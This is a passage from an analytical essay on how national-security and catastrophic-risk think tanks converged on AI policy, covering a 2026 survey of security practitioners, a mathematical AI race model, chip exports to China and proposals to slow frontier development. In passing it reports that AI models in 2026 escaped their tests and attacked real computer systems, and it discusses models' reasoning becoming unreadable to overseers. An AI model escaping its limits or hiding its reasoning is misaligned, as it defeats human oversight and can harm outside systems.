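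The order therefore stopped a model that might be unsafe, as someone worried about catastrophe might want, but its legal basis concerned foreigners. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order's terms would not have cut off that person's access. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, published in the national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Rasser (2026) proposes a better arrangement. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security of frontier models, with purpose-built emergency powers and protection against capture by industry. His plan differs from the rules that GovAI's Markus Anderljung and others proposed in 2023, but by 2026 a security specialist could argue for an AI regulator without basing the case on the risk of human extinction.

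The episode was also political. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity behind the June order, though he does not claim it was revenge. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence that the administration had come to share GovAI's fears.

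### What security practitioners think

The most direct evidence on what security specialists believe comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank founded in 2020 that works on ransomware, nuclear risk and AI. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, IST surveyed people who work on national security, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys, 16 of them through interviews. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had worked at the Pentagon.

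The survey's respondents ranked the threats from AI and estimated when AGI would arrive. They estimated the probability of losing control of AI and the probability of a catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths before 2050. They were also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Adversaries misusing AI, for example for biological or cyber weapons | 72% put it among their top three threats |
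| People gradually ceding agency to AI | 39% put it among their top three threats |
| Year AGI-like systems arrive | Median best guess 2032 |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%, middle half of answers from 15% to 75% |
| Probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Probability of extinction within 50 years | A majority said below 1% |
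| Speed or safety in AI development | 38% balanced, 32% leaned toward safety, 29% toward speed |

These answers are much closer to GovAI's concerns than one would expect from defense officials in 2018. But the respondents still put misuse well ahead of ceding agency to machines. They also seem to think people would usually survive a loss of control. Their median probability for such a loss within ten years was 33%, yet most put the chance of a catastrophe over a much longer period below 5%. Dafoe would probably have expected those two numbers to be closer, at least for very powerful systems.

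The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reported that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and their limit, so the 61% is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample. Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their limit and 16% put it in the same range. The other respondents may have had no firm view. Nearly a quarter said they were too uncertain to set a limit. The press release also reported that 33% of respondents expected to lose control of AI within ten years, but 33% was the median probability respondents gave.

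A larger problem is how IST found its sample. It recruited through professional networks and asked respondents to suggest others, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People with little interest in AI were unlikely to spend 30 to 50 minutes on the questions, even for $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who think AI is important. The survey therefore shows that many experienced security people take catastrophic risk seriously, but not that most of the profession does.

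Not all respondents accepted the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" either. One wrote that they were not "useful constructs to inform policy", and several suspected AI companies of defining the terms to attract investment.

### RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

RAND began in national security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in catastrophic risk, but the two now have a good deal in common. At RAND, which Matheny took over in 2022, researchers have studied catastrophe with the methods of defense analysis. In a 2024 exercise, Christopher Mouton and two colleagues had teams plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. They found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise was an early attempt to measure a risk that many people were only debating, though its result is weak evidence about the present risk because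 the chatbots of the time were far weaker than today's.

In 2025 RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd listed five national security problems that AGI might create. Some, such as sudden "wonder weapons" and shifts in the balance of power, are traditional security worries. The list also included non-experts making weapons of mass destruction and AI systems acting with their own agency. Mitre gave the keynote when IST presented its survey in September 2026, according to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. RAND's conception of national security is now broad enough to include most of what GovAI studies.

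IAPS moved in the other direction. Under Jenny Marron, its executive director at the end of 2025, it published eight major reports that year. Some remain close to its original concerns. In one, its researchers ask when AI companies need to coordinate so that people can still read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A company might get a better model by letting that reasoning become unreadable, and its competitors might then feel they had to follow, which is the kind of corner-cutting Dafoe worried about.

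Much of the rest of IAPS's work could have come from a security think tank. According to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), its researchers collected evidence that smugglers were taking large numbers of AI chips into China, studied data center security, and looked for gaps in the government's AI security workforce. They also proposed "differential access", which would give defenders better access than attackers to powerful AI hacking tools. Two bills in Congress drew on their work. The Chip Security Act used their research on checking where chips are, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act used their proposal to reward whistleblowers.

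IAPS did not begin as a China think tank, and it still wants protection against "dangerous concentrations of power". But a congressional staffer who knew it only from the two chip bills might well think it was founded to work on China.

### Why did they grow alike?

Funding explains some of the convergence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unchecked development of superintelligence and gave Dafoe one of his early grants, paid for IST's survey. When the two launched the project in 2025, they already planned to ask about AGI, superintelligence and a catastrophic loss of control (Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025)). Without that support, a security think tank might have asked more about drones. The funder's interest affected the questions but could not determine how respondents such as former generals answered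 them.

GovAI's new subjects are harder to explain by funding. Its donors in 2025 included Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had both backed it years earlier. Those donors may have changed their priorities, but new money from a defense company did not lead GovAI to study American competitiveness.

GovAI probably chose some of its subjects and language to suit the people in power. IAPS describes how American policy moved in 2025 toward innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI, and GovAI's American research moved the same way. In Britain, however, GovAI's researchers were still proposing a regulator for advanced AI. If they had become less worried about frontier models, they would presumably have dropped the subject in both countries. Giving each government what it can use is not dishonest, but it makes GovAI's work for Washington a poor guide to what its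 researchers fear most.

The bioterrorism estimate needs another explanation. Since at least 2020, Garfinkel had thought the classic arguments for an AI catastrophe were too vague. A center run by someone with that view would probably ask for named attackers, probabilities and outside reviewers, whoever was president. Models had also become capable enough to test by 2025, which they were not when Dafoe wrote his agenda.

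The same change in AI seems to be the main reason CSET moved toward GovAI. Once its researchers could learn about the frontier by studying existing systems, they could take up the topic without first changing their minds about the future. IST made a similar choice, and now runs a project on recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) alongside one on enforcing chip export controls. In October, it invited people from government, industry and research to discuss its survey (Verman and Karlen (2026), in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*).

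There is less evidence that individuals changed their beliefs. Several of IST's respondents said that their forecasts had shortened in recent months, but nobody had asked the same people these questions in 2019. The survey also closed on July 15, just before the public learned that AI models had broken out of their tests. IST could learn a lot by surveying the same 111 people again.

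## Where they still disagree: does a lead over China reduce the danger?

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and tighter chip controls would extend that lead to twelve. Some people would welcome the extra six months because American companies could use them to test their systems properly. Others expect Chinese companies to skip tests to catch up, and American companies to spend the time building even more powerful systems.

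The think tanks disagree about whether a larger American lead would make developers of advanced AI more careful or less. The answer depends on how the United States uses the extra time and how China reacts. Someone can want the United States to win and still think a larger lead would make a disaster more likely.

Views on this question do not follow the split between national security and catastrophic risk. A former Secretary of the Navy made one of the best arguments against relying on a lead, and one of the best-known advocates of relying on a lead is an AI executive who worries about catastrophe.

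### How a lead could pay for caution

A company a year ahead of its rivals, unlike one only a few weeks ahead, could hold back a worrying system for three months, fix it and still be in front. Anthropic argues on these grounds that a commanding lead for the democracies would avoid an unstable neck-and-neck race. A secure leader might also find it easier to negotiate, since it could make a small concession without losing first place.

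Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both a lead and a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the industry must slow down at this stage, but also that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He thinks a leading company can start a "Race to the Top" by making good practices attractive. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that a lead also speeds up the whole field.

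This method probably works less well on Chinese companies, which compete with Anthropic for few of the same recruits or customers. In Senate testimony, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) said the company refuses to serve businesses anywhere that are majority-owned from restricted countries such as China. A lead may give American companies time to be careful, but it gives them little influence over how careful Chinese companies are.

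### Danzig's warning about superiority

Richard Danzig wrote *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) as a warning to the national security community. He accepts that the American military has good reasons to seek technological superiority, chiefly that a stronger military deters attacks. But deterrence only works on someone who is deciding whether to attack, so it cannot prevent an engineered virus from accidentally leaking out of a laboratory.

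Danzig expected complex and opaque new technologies to lead to accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects". An emergent effect can occur when several systems interact, even if each works as its designers intended. For example, an American system might move ships closer whenever China raises its alert level, while a Chinese system raises the alert level whenever American ships move closer. Together they could bring the two navies close to war in an afternoon. Sabotage becomes more tempting as an army depends more on a system, because an enemy who cannot build anything as good may still be able to corrupt it.

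Superiority makes all this worse because other countries soon copy new technology, and many spend less on safety. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of systems, from one pair with two systems to 45 pairs with ten. Danzig therefore expected progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control, though he thought nobody could reliably estimate by how much. He also doubted that keeping "humans in the loop" would help much, and expected it to help less over time.

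Danzig wanted the military to plan for accidents as well as attacks, and to design systems whose failures people can recover from. He did not ask it to give up its lead, but he also wanted Washington to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

His argument is most convincing for weapons and software that many countries will use. It applies less well to the fear that one laboratory will build a system nobody can control, since that disaster could happen before anyone copied the system. His argument also gives some support to export controls, which slow the spread of technology to less careful users.

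Paul Scharre, Danzig's colleague at CNAS, went further the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2019). He argued that the real danger for each country was the perception of a race, rather than falling behind, because that perception would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from GovAI's former host, the Future of Humanity Institute, also models the worry about corner-cutting mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the losers chose.

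A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing. If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, a team that cuts its safety a little raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

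The answer changes with what the teams know. Here *x* is the winner's capability and ∆ is its lead over the second team:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is low | Chance of disaster when µ is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
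| Everyone's | ∆/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], if µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Suppose two teams hate each other (*e* = 1) and µ = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team's capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

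The same formulas give these chances of disaster in other cases:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 42% |

Less hostility always makes the race safer, and ignorance is the safest condition in every column. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, for example, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is rarely weak, so going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

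### Lead divided by enmity

American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other's models, so the last row is the most relevant to them. In that row the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, ∆/*e*. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To draw level, its rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3 to the rival, so it has no reason to cut its safety to catch up, and the leader has no reason to go below 0.6.

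Both sides of the argument about China can use this formula, because doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity. Suppose export controls increase the lead from 0.3 to 0.45. If they also raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 25%. If they raise enmity to 0.9, it rises to 50%. The controls make the race safer only if they raise the lead by a larger percentage than they raise enmity. Researchers can roughly measure the lead, but nobody has a good way to measure enmity.

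The model has only one moment of choice, whereas a real leader with a secure lead could stop halfway, study what its system does and decide again. The model also assumes that the leader will take every precaution it can without losing. A real company might prefer to use its lead to sell more products.

An even bigger problem is that the teams in the race are companies rather than countries. If the two best developers are both American and nearly level, ∆ is tiny however far behind the Chinese companies are. A national lead would then allow more caution only if something stopped the American companies from racing each other.

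In a discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that the model has no regulator and treats safety purely as a drawback, although a safer system may also work better in practice.

GovAI's founder later helped build a model that fits two rival states more closely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a country will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is fairly weak, the weaker country waits until it has caught up before doing anything risky. If it is more capable and the two are bitter enemies, it may not wait. Chip controls could therefore reduce the danger by keeping China's developers weak, or increase it by making China more hostile, much as in the older model.

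### Should the United States sell China advanced chips?

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and the Commerce Department issued its rule in January. Chip policy directly affects the size of the US lead, so several think tanks tried to estimate how much the sales would change it.

CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 1.7 million of them to American customers. Under the rule, Chinese companies could buy half as many as American customers had, or 850,000. Similar chips from AMD would bring the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, and it could reach 2.3 million if the government allowed every newly eligible chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to a million chips.

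IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that selling China as many of the chips as the limit allowed would raise its total processing power to more than three and a half times the level projected for 2026. It also concluded that the government could not control who used the chips or for what, so some would help the Chinese military. Although IAPS started from catastrophic risk and CNAS from national security, their estimates of the number of chips were almost the same.

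Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the White House and then Anthropic, told the senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chris McGuire, who worked on the 2022 controls, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that American policy since then had been to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A later change of policy could restore the controls, as another contributor to the same collection pointed out, but Chinese companies would still have the chips they had already bought.

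The best case for selling chips to China is that the sales keep Chinese AI companies reliant on American technology. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes this argument and adds that the sales take money from Chinese chipmakers and pay for American research. ITIF objected only to the government's 25% fee, which it thought would undermine these benefits.

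CSET's Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn made a related argument in 2020, proposing to deny China chipmaking equipment but let most Chinese customers buy the chips. Chhabra, another former CSET researcher, has moved far from that position, as his testimony shows. Khan has also changed his emphasis and now warns against unlimited sales of more advanced chips.

An older American chip can still be a large improvement for a Chinese buyer, so it matters whether a seller compares its chips with the best American ones or the best Chinese ones. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. Yet the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip, and 50% more memory bandwidth.

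There is reasonable evidence that the shortage of chips slows Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that China's best models were several months or more behind, and that its AI laboratories, especially startups, lacked computing power because of export controls and a shortage of capital. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that such limits, together with Beijing's own priorities, have led Chinese developers to compete on other measures of progress, so the controls may have changed their goals as well as their speed.

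ITIF's argument from dependence would be much weaker if Chinese companies bought H200s in large numbers and China's chipmakers still improved just as quickly. If Chinese developers stayed only a few months behind for years without American chips, export controls would be delaying them very little, and supporters of the controls should reconsider. People who mainly fear a race would want to know whether Chinese companies have shortened their safety tests since 2022. Good evidence on this would be more useful than another estimate of how many chips China might buy.

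### Should frontier developers slow down?

In September 2026 the leaders of several American AI companies began asking for a slower pace themselves. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". That summer, AI models had escaped their limits and attacked real computer systems, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk soon endorsed it.

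Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development, and that Washington seek coordination with China. He also wanted to keep China behind. In *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In his plan, the lead makes a slowdown feasible.

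Some American politicians rejected the idea because of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies to be accountable for what they built, but also thought it important to stay ahead. Leavy (2026) made the objection in the headline *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

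In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) attacks the plan from the opposite direction. He agrees that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but doesn't want the leading company to set the pace for everyone else. That company has an obvious interest in rules that slow its competitors, even if its worries are sincere.

Others doubted that the companies could carry it out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, points out that they have not agreed on what a slower pace means. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power goes into new ones, or how a company divides its resources between selling models and developing them. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer 2026), Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". The race model supports this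 worry because it assumes that only the winner's precautions count.

Scott Singer, Leicht's colleague, is somewhat more hopeful about Washington. Leicht stresses that President Trump is not interested and that Congress will probably not act in time. Singer replies that the companies and the government still work closely together on national security, whatever they say in public.

Amodei's second essay, at the end of November, was more specific. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve AI. He again called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. According to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by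 at least six weeks.

This is some evidence that a leading company will give up part of its lead to be more cautious. It also shows how little a company may be willing to do alone. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted, presumably because a law would make competitors wait too.

A 90-day delay would use up half of the American lead if that lead is six months, as Jake Sullivan estimates. It could use up all of it if the Asia Society is right that the lead is only two to three months. The actual loss would be smaller because a company could do other work during the delay, but it would recur with every new generation of models.

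Milder safety rules would shrink the American lead much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the usual proposals would set American developers back by perhaps 1 to 2%. It puts American computing power at about ten times China's, so a 2% loss would still leave 9.8 times as much. This is a good answer to the claim that any safety rule would lose the race, but it does not apply to a delay of several months.

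The importance of a few months' lead also depends on how fast AI progresses. In 2025 CSET's Helen Toner told ChinaTalk that AI might stay "jagged", much better at some tasks than others. Toner thought this would make an extremely fast takeoff less likely and give governments time to adapt. Losing three months would then be unfortunate but rarely decisive. In the faster scenario, which Toner considered less likely, automated researchers make ten years' progress in six months. A country that started three months late might then end up years behind its rival, but any country might lose control of its AI just as quickly if it started carelessly.

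Anthropic's delay will be a small test. If outside evaluators find serious faults during the extra weeks, the case for waiting will be stronger. If they find nothing while Chinese developers catch up by about six weeks, Johnson and Bessent will have a better argument. One short delay can't settle the question, because a single good release from either country could change the gap by as much. Several delays at more than one company would be much better evidence.

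### Can Washington and Beijing agree on limits?

Beijing's first response to Amodei's September essay was negative. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", and the state-backed *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Chinese experts told Qi, who writes for the same newspaper, that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI were trying to contain China.

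These official sources have an interest in making this complaint, but it has some substance. In a single essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation on safety and for a ban on selling it chips. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, accuses him of overlooking the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept the complaint but still want to use American pressure. They expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so they want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to win limits that bind both countries. They would bargain with the American lead, whereas Amodei wants to keep it during the talks.

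Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, see much less value in a lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop dangerous advances in AI until developers can make them safely. It would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but let people keep using today's safe applications. Much of the plan covers verification, because the two governments don't trust each other. Neither country would need to be ahead if the agreement worked, but if it failed because one side cheated, the other would probably regret having stopped.

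Other analysts recommend smaller steps. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Carnegie's Matt Sheehan calls for "AI safety in parallel", which he presents as modest but vital. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, recommended that the September talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

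Even modest talks face practical problems. After visiting Shanghai in 2025, Toner said the two countries had no dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence because "there is no agreement on what the problem is". At one discussion there, the Chinese organizers could not agree whether to talk only about superintelligence or about AI development in general. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy. A Chinese official who wants to discuss a dangerous model may therefore have no American counterpart who understands it and has the authority to make commitments.

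The United States and China agree most about criminals and terrorists. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) lists cyberattacks, the spread of powerful models and misuse by nonstate groups among their shared concerns. In September they agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, similar to the reporting system Danzig recommended in 2018. Such a channel could help in an emergency without either country giving up its position in the AI race.

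The history of nuclear weapons is mixed evidence on whether a lead makes agreement easier. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), an article on GovAI's website, describes the failure of the Baruch Plan, the first attempt at international control. The United States had the only atomic bombs at the time, and the treaties on testing and proliferation came later, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that a country will not agree to stay permanently behind. But the years without an agreement were very dangerous, and nuclear tests are easier to detect than a computer program.

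Singer thinks that China's position may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, and that the science of verification is still at an early stage. Skeptics would have less reason to doubt an agreement if inspectors could tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing without learning a company's secrets. Inspectors would still have to be careful about what they reported, because in the race model two hostile teams can become more reckless when they learn how close they are. People who favor an agreement should worry if a Chinese model escapes its limits, as American ones did in 2026, and Beijing does not use the new channel to tell Washington.
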